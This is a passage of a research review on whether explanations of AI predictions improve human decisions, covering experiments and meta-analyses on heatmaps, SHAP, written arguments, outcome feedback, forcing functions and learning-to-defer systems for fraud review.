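In June 2026, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues reported an experiment on why explained advice is so persuasive, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people to judge whether used cars cost more or less than $15,000, and about half of them saw SHAP explanations of a model's predictions. The researchers altered the model's inputs so that it was right exactly half the time, which meant that following it more often brought no benefit. Over 12 cars, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times on average,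 and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

Participants who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both beliefs were associated with more switches to wrong answers. Once the analysis accounted for those beliefs, greater perceived transparency was associated with fewer such switches, as designers of explanations hope. But the associations through the two beliefs were stronger, so greater perceived transparency was associated with more mistakes overall.

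That account is plausible, but most of it rests on correlations between people's opinions and their behaviour. The researchers randomised who saw an explanation, but not who found the AI transparent. Someone inclined to trust machines might report more transparency and trust, and switch more often, without any of these causing the others. Seeing an explanation correlated only weakly with wrong switches (0.105), which could easily be chance in a group of 200. Matschak and colleagues offer a possible reason for overreliance, but little direct evidence that the explanations increased it.

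Explanations can also be wrong independently of the advice. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), an experiment with 136 people, found that incorrect explanations affected how people relied on the AI and how well they did with its help.

### Why people rate explanations as helpful

In the document-matching experiment, most people approved of highlights that made their answers worse, and the fraud analysts felt surer with explanations that didn't improve their decisions. Buçinca and colleagues had warned of this in 2020, in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*. They compared two common ways to evaluate explanations, proxy tasks and people's opinions of a system, with a real decision task about nutrition. According to Spillner and colleagues' summary, neither measure predicted how well people would do on the actual decisions, and people could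 prefer one explanation but decide better with another.

Bansal and colleagues found the same mismatch between how useful people found the AI's help and how accurate their decisions were. On the beer reviews, 57% of people who saw only the prediction and confidence called the help useful, compared with 70% of those who also saw hand-picked phrases, which included some for the other side when the model's confidence was low. The gap was similar for book reviews and larger for LSAT questions, but accuracy was no better on any of the three tasks.

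Part of the reason is that people rarely find out about the harm. In the example with a model that is right 80% of the time, the explanation raises agreement between person and model from 84% to 91%, but accuracy rises by only one point. Agreement feels like confirmation, and dropping a right answer because of a convincing reason feels no different from being corrected. In most workplaces, people learn the correct answer late or never.

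Explanations also give people a sense of understanding that may be false. People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In a study by He and colleagues, participants who felt they understood the system better also tended to rely on it too much. For this reason, the researchers think the illusion explains their results.

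People's approval of explanations may be partly deserved, because ratings can reflect benefits other than accuracy. In the sample of comments that Bansal and colleagues analysed, about 9% of the people with explanations said they used them to skim the text faster. Only about 5% said they used them to check the model's reasoning, the use that would help people catch its mistakes.

Explanations don't always make people more confident. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people were slightly more confident with AI advice than without it, but there was no evidence that adding an explanation raised their confidence further. Each person also tended to be more accurate on the decisions they felt surer about. Confidence can therefore help identify which of a person's decisions are sound, but it can still be a poor guide to which display they should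 use.

A bank that chose explanations by asking staff which were clearest could reject ones that improve decisions at least as much. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, participants found feature attributions significantly easier to understand than counterfactual explanations, which showed how the application would have to change for the model to decide differently. Yet the estimated gain in accuracy was at least as large with the counterfactual explanations, although neither gain met the study's strict threshold for significance.

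## The studies taken together, and the cases where explanations helped

Most of the experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, can detect smaller effects, and they have found an average gain in accuracy close to zero. But a few careful experiments found much larger gains, including one in which factory inspectors made far fewer mistakes when they saw a heatmap alongside the model's score.

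### The average added effect

Studies score performance in different ways, so a meta-analysis usually converts each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individuals' results. In the document-matching experiment, that standard deviation was about 20 percentage points, so a standardised difference of 0.1 would be about 2 percentage points of accuracy.

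Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles and made two comparisons. The last column converts the results using the same 20 points.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval | Rough size in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 10 points |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 2 points |

Most of the improvement over unaided work therefore seems to come from the model's prediction rather than the explanation. This split is approximate because the two comparisons draw on different sets of results.

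Even the 2 points may be an overestimate. Haag graded every study with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers, for example, how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. The added effect of explanations was 0.05 (not significant) in the 17 studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in the 12 with some concerns and 0.28 in the 4 with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect drops to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

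(The paper counts the 0.11 as significant, with a p-value of 0.02, but the interval it gives includes zero, so one of those numbers must be wrong.)

In the comparison with no support, the low-risk studies found the larger effect, so weak methods did not inflate the result. There are also only four high-risk studies, so one unusual team could affect the high-risk result. Still, the low-risk figure is the most trustworthy estimate of what an explanation adds, and it is compatible with no effect.

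Feature attributions on their own had an added effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19). The added effect was 0.07 for explanations by example and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, neither of them significant. The three types did not differ significantly from each other, and the interval for counterfactuals is more than twice as wide as the one for attributions, so these results do not show that attributions work best.

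Haag concludes that the effect of an explanation depends heavily on the setting. That may be right, but the variation comes mostly from a handful of results. Removing five of the 68 comparisons cut the share of variation that chance can't account for from 50% to 15%, and left the average effect at 0.10. This is only suggestive, because removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike. It is consistent with explanations making very little difference in most experiments and helping or hurting considerably in a few.

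### What the average leaves out

Haag included only experiments in which each person worked under one condition, which excludes designs like the two fraud experiments, where the same analysts worked in every arm. Each answer had to be either right or wrong, which excludes numerical estimates such as apartment prices. Haag also left out experiments where people had to predict the model's output or saw the explanation only after deciding.

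This comparison also omits decision time, workload, confidence and learning. An explanation that halved the time per case without changing accuracy would appear useless, and one that slowed people down, as SHAP did with the fraud analysts, would appear harmless.

The studies also differed in what they showed people who got no explanation. Some showed only the model's prediction, and others also showed its confidence. An explanation has less to add when people can already see the model's confidence, so an average over both kinds of study may not be accurate for either.

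### Two other meta-analyses

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) asked the same question four years earlier in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found that people did better with explained advice than with no support, but not detectably better than with predictions alone. According to Haag, their estimate of the added effect of explanations was about as small as the new one, and it probably wasn't significant because they had only nine articles. The new estimate is more precise because it draws on three times as many.

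In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with a standardised difference of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). They did much better than people working alone, with a difference of 0.64, although Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers are more likely to publish favourable results of this kind.

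Including an explanation in the display made no significant difference to either figure, and neither did showing the model's confidence. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because the analysis did not require experiments to have a score-only arm, only results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The test therefore compares results with and without explanations even when they come from different tasks, and the other differences between experiments could easily hide a benefit of 2 points.

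What did matter was who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of the AI (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
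| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, skilled people already have the judgement that an explanation needs to supply, and unskilled people can't easily get it from a list of reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to pay less attention to explanations, but *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same papers, found better results where people also learned whether their answers were right.

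### Factory inspectors and radiologists

The strongest evidence that explanations can help professionals comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues' *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). They ran two preregistered experiments. In each, they randomly assigned real experts to groups, one of which saw only the model's score.

In the first experiment, in the summer of 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All of them saw a picture of a faultless board for reference and a quality score from 0 to 100. Some also saw a heatmap marking where the model suspected a defect, such as a missing component. In the second experiment, in early 2024, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. All of them saw a score, and some also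 saw a heatmap.

Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the accuracy people would have with equal numbers of faulty and sound cases.

| Who decided | Balanced accuracy | Defects or lesions caught | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions overruled | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with score | 88.6% | 82.0% | 93.5% | 86.4% | 5.0 s |
| Inspectors with score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 4.9 s |
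| Factory model alone | 95.6% | 92.9% | – | – | – |
| Radiologists with score | 79.1% | 90.4% | 72.4% | 57.7% | 10.7 s |
| Radiologists with score and heatmap | 83.8% | 90.4% | 82.1% | 50.8% | 10.3 s |
| X-ray model alone | 82.2% | 71.4% | – | – | – |

The gain for inspectors was 7.7 points, plus or minus about 4. The average worker missed 5 of the 28 defects and rejected about 8 good boards with the score alone, but missed only 2 defects and rejected about 1 good board with the heatmap. Workers took no longer with the heatmap, and nearly three-quarters of those who had it did better than the model.

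The radiologists' gain of 4.7 points is also statistically significant, but it came from fewer false alarms, which fell with the heatmap from about 14 to about 10 of the 43 clear X-rays. The radiologists caught no more lesions. They also overruled fewer of the model's mistakes, so the heatmap made them follow the model more when it was right and, apparently, when it was wrong.

That worked well because the model was usually right. The published rates imply that it was wrong on only 5 of the 50 X-rays, an accuracy of 90%. By the formula from the last section, the change in the radiologists' behaviour adds about 8 points of ordinary accuracy with such a model, but would add only about 1 point with a model that was right half the time.

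The inspectors would still have improved with a less accurate model, since they became better both at following correct predictions and at rejecting wrong ones. But the evidence that they caught more of the model's mistakes is weak, because the factory model misjudged only 5 of the 200 boards. The rise from 86.4% to 96.9% in the share of mistakes caught means that the average inspector caught 4.8 of those five instead of 4.3. Nearly all of the practical gain came from inspectors overruling the model less often when it was right, which was 97.5% of the time.

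Nobody told the participants how accurate the model was. In the hotel-review experiment, one sentence stating the model's accuracy helped people at least as much as a heatmap did, so a sentence like that might have provided some of the heatmap's benefit here too. There was also no placebo heatmap, so we don't know how much of the effect depended on the heatmap marking the right place.

I still expect that putting the red patch in the right place matters a great deal for circuit boards, because a worker can compare that spot with the reference picture and see whether a component is missing.

 

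When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained online workers, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the professionals. The researchers had expected explanations to work by letting experts compare the model's reasoning with their own knowledge. The online workers had no such knowledge, which suggests that the heatmaps helped mainly by showing people where to look.

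### Clinicians and a biased model

Heatmaps on chest X-rays had much less effect in a larger medical experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states why patients had acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have more than one. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and X-ray.

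The clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI, and their accuracy was 73.0%. They then diagnosed six more with AI. For three of the six, the predictions came from an ordinary model, and for the other three, from a model that the team had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas that had most influenced each prediction.

| Model | Change in accuracy with prediction alone | Change with prediction and heatmap |
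|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an obviously biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density reveals age, and not the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

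The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the lost points, which is not statistically significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have given some protection, but they fell well short of undoing the damage. This matters to regulators because the US Food and Drug Administration has called for models whose reasoning clinicians can review, partly in the hope that clinicians will notice errors.

Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with a gain of 1.5 points, the same as the gap between 2.9 and 4.4 here, and suggest that showing people biased explanations had lowered their trust in the sound ones. That could explain part of the difference. The tasks also differ. A lung lesion is in one place, and a radiologist who looks there may be able to tell whether it is real. The cause of respiratory failure depends on the patient's history and blood tests as well as the X-ray, so looking at the marked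 area isn't enough to determine the cause. A clinician who notices that the model relied on bones learns that the prediction is unreliable, but still has to make the diagnosis.

Other medical results are mixed for similar reasons. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers showed participants only correct advice, so we can't tell from the experiment whether explanations would help with a real model, which would sometimes be wrong.

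### Arguments that people can follow

Written explanations produced the largest gain of all in one recent experiment and no gain in its companion. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people two kinds of reasoning problem, with an AI that was right on 60% of each kind. The problems were visual puzzles with a panel missing from a grid of shapes, and LSAT logic questions of the kind Bansal and colleagues had used.

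The visual puzzle study had 100 participants in five groups. The group without AI was right 24.6% of the time, and the four groups with AI were right 53.5–60.5% of the time. Adding a heatmap, a written explanation from a language model, or the probability of each answer did not significantly improve accuracy over the prediction alone. In an earlier experiment with 27 people, explanations had raised confidence but not accuracy.

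The LSAT questions went differently, with 20 people in each group:

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Followed right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Prediction and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

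The language model's explanations added 24 points, and the people who read them did better than the AI alone. They followed more of the right predictions and corrected more of the wrong ones, so the gain does not depend on the model being accurate. They still left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

These groups are small, and the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrections, probably because of a copying error. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on its size. The explanations were also written arguments rather than feature attributions. Readers could check each step of an argument because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A loan application doesn't settle whether the applicant will repay, and the GPT-4 chatbot in the experiment by He and colleagues brought no such gain.

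### People who review alerts

Fraud review is one example of work in which a model raises alerts and a person decides which are real. The research on such work is less helpful than a reader would expect from the papers' titles, because few of the experiments isolate the effect of the explanation.

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, isolated the effect of explanations, but with students on a proxy task. In their main experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly classed people as earning more than $50,000 a year. For each of ten cases, they answered first with the facts and the model's confidence, then again with SHAP values added. Accuracy was 59% without SHAP values and 61% with them. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a limit set by the researchers, ruled out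 a change of 5 percentage points or more in either direction.

That is more informative than a merely non-significant result. It may make SHAP look less useful than it is, though, because the students had already committed to an answer before they saw the explanation.

A second experiment avoided this problem by showing participants each case only once, with or without SHAP. The 57 participants, mostly graduate students, judged whether a model was right about pupils' results in mathematics. SHAP again made no significant difference to their decisions, but the estimate was too imprecise to say much. In the written reasons for one pupil, 2 of the 20 people without SHAP mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw SHAP give it a large value. The explanation directed people's attention as intended, but did not detectably improve their decisions.

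*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) reports a much more favourable result for security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four displays. Accuracy was 65% when the display showed only the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written reason, 78% with a statement of what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with both confidence and a written reason.

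Comparing confidence alone with confidence plus a reason comes close to measuring the effect of adding the reason, and 17 points would be a very large effect. But each percentage summarises only 96 decisions, and the reported statistics are hard to reconcile with so few. If the decisions were independent, differences of this size would give a test statistic of about 3, but the paper reports 18.4. It also doesn't report how often the AI was right, so readers can't tell whether people got better at judging when to follow the AI or just followed it more often. Rajhans describes the findings as preliminary, and they should carry little weight until someone replicates them.

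Two further studies do not support a conclusion about explanations. In one, *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), 13 people without professional experience classified network intrusions 21.1% more accurately and 24% faster with an assistant that suggested which information to examine. The assistant also displayed SHAP values, but the experiment tested the suggestions and the display only together.

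In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observed six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency, whose job is to find sexual offences that the same person may have committed. A model ranked the most likely matches, and coloured cells showed how much each of five features, such as distance and the victim's age, had contributed. Eye-tracking over 16 sessions showed that the analysts looked at these features. They also often checked the model's suggestions against the underlying evidence, in a separate table of the offender's behaviour in each crime. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the coloured cells led to better decisions.

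### What might separate the positive cases

Three differences could explain why explanations helped in some of these experiments and not in others: whether people could quickly check what the explanation pointed to, how accurate the model was, and what the comparison group saw.

| Task and explanation | Could people check it quickly? | Model's accuracy | Comparison group saw | Added effect on accuracy |
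|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards, heatmap | Yes, against a reference picture | 97.5% | Score | +7.7 points (balanced) |
| Lung lesions, heatmap | Partly | 90% | Score | +4.7 points (balanced) |
| LSAT questions, written argument | Yes, by following the argument | 60% | Prediction | +24 points |
| Visual puzzles, heatmap or written explanation | Apparently not | 60% | Prediction | Not significant |
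| Respiratory failure, heatmap | Not from the X-ray alone | Not stated | Prediction | +1.5 points |
| Income, SHAP | No | Not stated | Confidence score | +2 points, not significant |

The results best fit the idea that explanations help by letting people check the model's answer. In the two clearest successes, people could inspect the evidence for an answer in less time than it would take to find it themselves, as Fok and Weld, and Vasconcelos and colleagues, would predict. The semantic highlights in the document-matching task worked the same way.

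The model's accuracy can't fully account for the results, because the largest gain came with a model that was right only 60% of the time. Accuracy matters most where people can't recognise the model's mistakes, which seems partly true of the radiologists.

How much an explanation can improve decisions depends on how well the comparison group does without one. The radiologists who saw only a score rejected 28% of the model's correct predictions, and the LSAT participants who saw only a prediction failed to follow 38% of them. A group that knew how accurate the model was might have followed it more, leaving less room for an explanation to help.

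This is a hypothesis, formed after the results were known and from a small number of experiments. Knowing that an explanation helped makes it easy to conclude that people could check something quickly. A fair test would repeat the circuit-board experiment with a less accurate model, tell every group how accurate it is, and give one group heatmaps that mark random places. If the benefit comes from checking, the real heatmaps should keep most of their advantage and the random ones should have none.

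## Other ways of helping the decision-maker, and their results

If explanations help mainly when people can check the answer, a fraud team might gain more by changing what analysts learn from past decisions, when they see the advice, or which cases they get. Researchers have tried all three, but have seldom measured how much each adds to showing the score alone. The clearest evidence is on telling people afterwards whether they were right, which improved predictions slightly in one large randomised experiment and made no clear difference in a second. Most fraud research on these alternatives uses automated benchmarks, in which no person makes a decision.

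### Telling people whether they were right

Outcome feedback means showing someone the correct answer after each decision. It might teach a fraud analyst that the model is usually right about new accounts but often wrong about gifts sent to another address. The analyst would then know which of the reasons shown to take seriously, so feedback could make explanations more useful.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for this pattern in the 74 papers from the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They recorded which experiments gave feedback, then compared people and AI working together with whichever did better alone. A negative number means that the combination did worse. These are the estimates in the December 2025 version:

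| Experiments | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In experiments without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback made a difference.

The revised version of August 2026 has a more cautious title, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, and describes the results as correlational. The caution is justified, because only 10 of the 74 papers gave participants feedback, and none of those 10 randomly assigned who received it. The experiments with feedback may have gone better for other reasons. Many of their results come from Bansal and colleagues, who deliberately chose tasks on which people and the model were about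 equally accurate, which makes it easier for the two together to be more accurate than either alone, with or without feedback. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks got feedback, but seeing explanations in addition to the model's prediction and confidence did not improve their decisions.

Two experiments that randomised both feedback and explanations provide more direct evidence. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021, final version 2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues asked 1,511 online participants how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating. Participants made their own predictions, then revised them after seeing those of a model that was right about 79% of the time. One group saw the model's predictions without an explanation, another also saw a chart of SHAP values for the model as a whole, and another also saw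 a LIME chart for each couple. Half of each group learned the real outcome after each couple, so the design measures the added effect of both feedback and explanations.

Feedback reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment (p = 0.003) and by about 0.05 in the second, which was not significant. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference in either experiment. Explanations also worked no better with feedback than without it, contrary to what Berger and colleagues found across studies. But participants had only 12 couples to learn from, including two for practice, while an analyst who reviews orders every day has far more cases to learn from.

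Feedback had a larger effect on how far people followed the model. Ahn and colleagues measured this with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{first prediction}-\text{final prediction}}{\text{first prediction}-\text{model's prediction}}.$$

Suppose someone's first prediction is 40% and the model's is 80%. A final prediction of 60% gives a weight of 0.5, and one of 80% gives a weight of 1. If the person goes past the model to 90%, the weight is 1.25, and if they move away from it to 30%, the weight is −0.25. With feedback, the average weight rose, but both extremes also became more common. People went past the model's prediction in 21% of cases instead of 8%, and moved away from it in 7% instead of 3%. They often moved away just after the model's advice had turned out worse than their own first guess. One wrong prediction is weak evidence about a model that is right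 four times out of five, so these people were probably overreacting to single outcomes.

People can learn from feedback quickly when an adviser is consistently good or bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot. Depending on the group, it had argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the earlier conversations. With feedback, people followed the chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which chatbot to trust.

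A fraud model is much harder to judge because it is right about many orders and wrong about others. The retailer's analysts get feedback in their normal work, but feedback in fraud review is bound to be incomplete. A retailer usually learns that it approved a fraudulent order when the cardholder disputes the charge. It may never learn that an order it declined was legitimate, so analysts hear more about mistaken approvals than mistaken declines.

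### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick, habitual decision so that the person has to think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" as examples. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions for AI advice:

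- **Update:** people decide on their own, then see the advice and may change their answer.
- **On demand:** the advice appears only if people click a button to ask for it.
- **Wait:** the advice appears after 30 seconds.

The 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in each with one that had less carbohydrate but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and suggested replacements, giving the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each as an explanation. Two comparison displays showed this advice and its explanation immediately, and one of them added a note about the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

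| Result | No AI | Explained advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy was only 1 point higher than with immediate advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. People must therefore have done worse when the AI was right, finding the ingredient in roughly 67% of those meals instead of 72%.

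By the same arithmetic, the forcing designs would have been about 7 points ahead if the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way. They therefore look more promising for doubtful cases, such as those in a review band, than for a model's decisions in general. When the AI was wrong, people made better decisions with forcing than when they saw the advice and explanation immediately. But everyone who saw the AI's advice also saw an explanation, so the experiment did not test whether an explanation with forcing improves on a score alone.

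The forcing designs lost less approval than the paper's summary suggests. Buçinca and colleagues write that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. On five-point scales, though, average trust was 3.72 with the forcing designs and 3.91 with immediate advice, and willingness to use the system often was 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was significant, although people did find the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64). There is stronger evidence of a conflict between approval and good decisions in the finding that higher ratings for trust and liking correlated with worse decisions when the AI was wrong.

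The benefits also varied with how much people enjoy mental effort, which psychologists call need for cognition. Among high scorers, the share who found both the right ingredient and its best replacement despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding just the ingredient. Jones and colleagues likewise found that people with a high need for cognition were the best at resisting a chatbot's persuasion.

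Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Deciding before seeing the advice doesn't reliably protect people either. Everyone in the loan experiment by He and colleagues did this for each application, and those who then saw only the recommendation still followed it 70% of the time when it was wrong. Deciding first can also make people too stubborn. In the student experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants rejected about half of the corrections they needed.

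### Showing similar past cases

A list of reasons shows an analyst why an order got its score, but not how often similar orders turned out to be fraudulent. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), Weerts and colleagues, who also ran the SHAP experiments with students, present a display they designed to provide this information. It shows past cases similar to the new alert to help the analyst judge how far to trust the prediction. The display measures similarity using post-hoc explanations, so two cases can count as similar because the model scored them for similar reasons.

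Suppose the model gives an order a high score because the account is new and the addresses don't match. If the display shows ten earlier orders that scored high for the same two reasons, and eight of them were legitimate, the analyst has reason to give the score less weight.

Weerts and colleagues used simulated users to compare the display with the model's score, and four analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, rated its usability. Neither test measured people's decisions, so the display's added effect on fraud analysts' decisions is unknown. On other tasks, showing people similar cases has had mixed results. It added about 8 points of accuracy over the prediction alone when people judged hotel reviews, but Haag's pooled estimate for explanations by example was small and not significant.

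### Sending each case to the right person

The retailer's review band sends people the orders that the model is unsure about. This works badly if people are no better than the model on those orders. A method called learning to defer also predicts how well people will do on each case, then gives the case to the model or the analyst most likely to be right.

Feedzai, the fraud-prevention company behind the first analyst experiment, has worked on this for several years. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that the method often needs data organisations don't have, such as a human decision on every case. Fraud teams normally have only one analyst's decision per alert, because paying the whole team to review the same alert would be wasteful.

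Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed a system called DeCCaF that can learn from one decision per alert. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the chance that an alert is fraudulent, and so the chance that an automatic decision would be right.
2. A second model, trained on past decisions by the whole team, estimates the chance that each analyst would be right about that alert.
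3. An optimisation program assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, within the number that each analyst can handle.

In training, the first two models give more weight to cases where a mistake costs more. The third step then solves

$$\max_{A}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{j}P_{ij}\,A_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{j}A_{ij}=1,\qquad\sum_{i}A_{ij}=H_j,$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the estimated chance that decision-maker $j$ is right about alert $i$, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ gets that alert and 0 otherwise, and $H_j$ is the number of alerts that $j$ has to take.

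A small invented case shows why it matters to assign the whole batch together. Ana and Ben can each take one of two alerts, and their chances of being right are:

| | First alert | Second alert |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 85% |
| Ben | 80% | 60% |

A system that assigns the alerts in order gives the first one to Ana, who is more likely than Ben to get it right, and then has to give Ben the second. On average, they will get 1.5 of the two right. If Ben takes the first and Ana takes the second, the average is 1.65.

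Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications generated from anonymised real ones. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided them equally among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. In the main cost setting, accepting a fraudulent application costs 1 unit and rejecting an honest one costs 0.057, so one missed fraud is as bad as about 18 wrongly rejected applicants. The table gives the cost of mistakes per 100 alerts. In the last column, the alert model flags more applications because it is allowed to wrongly flag 15% of honest applicants instead of 5%.

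| Who decides | Fewer alerts | More alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: reject every alert | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier only | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Classifier and analysts, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Older learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

DeCCaF cut costs by about 15% compared with random assignment when there were fewer alerts, and by 9% when there were more. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% across six settings with different costs and numbers of alerts. In one of them, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

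All of these savings come from simulated analysts. The researchers created each analyst's decisions by flipping some of the right answers, with a probability that depended on the application and the alert model's score. Real analysts also get tired, change their habits and respond to instructions from managers, which would make their mistakes harder to predict. In *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, Alves and colleagues created 50 simulated analysts who resembled real experts in how consistent they were and how often they agreed. They found that the ranking of learning-to-defer methods changed considerably depending on which analysts were available, so a bank can't assume that the best method in a benchmark will be the best for its own team.

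Even a successful system could lead to unfair assessments of staff. If it sends the hardest alerts to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise, and a manager who looks only at error rates may conclude that the analyst's work has got worse. Alves and colleagues suggest also giving every analyst some randomly chosen alerts, which would allow fair comparisons and supply new training data. Applicants can be harmed too. *FiFAR* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the benchmark data, notes that a false alarm can leave someone without a bank account, and that models trained on these data tend to raise more false alarms about people aged 50 or over.

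Learning to defer can be combined with any display, since it determines which analyst gets an alert, not what the analyst sees. A trial could show every analyst the same score and assign alerts at random in one arm and by predicted skill in the other. A small team would probably gain less than a large one, because the system has fewer people to choose from.

### Language models that investigate the case

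A language model with access to an organisation's records can look up an account's history, compare it with earlier cases and write a report. The main appeal is that this might save time. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) cites an industry estimate that teams fighting financial crime spend about 27% of their working hours on false alarms.

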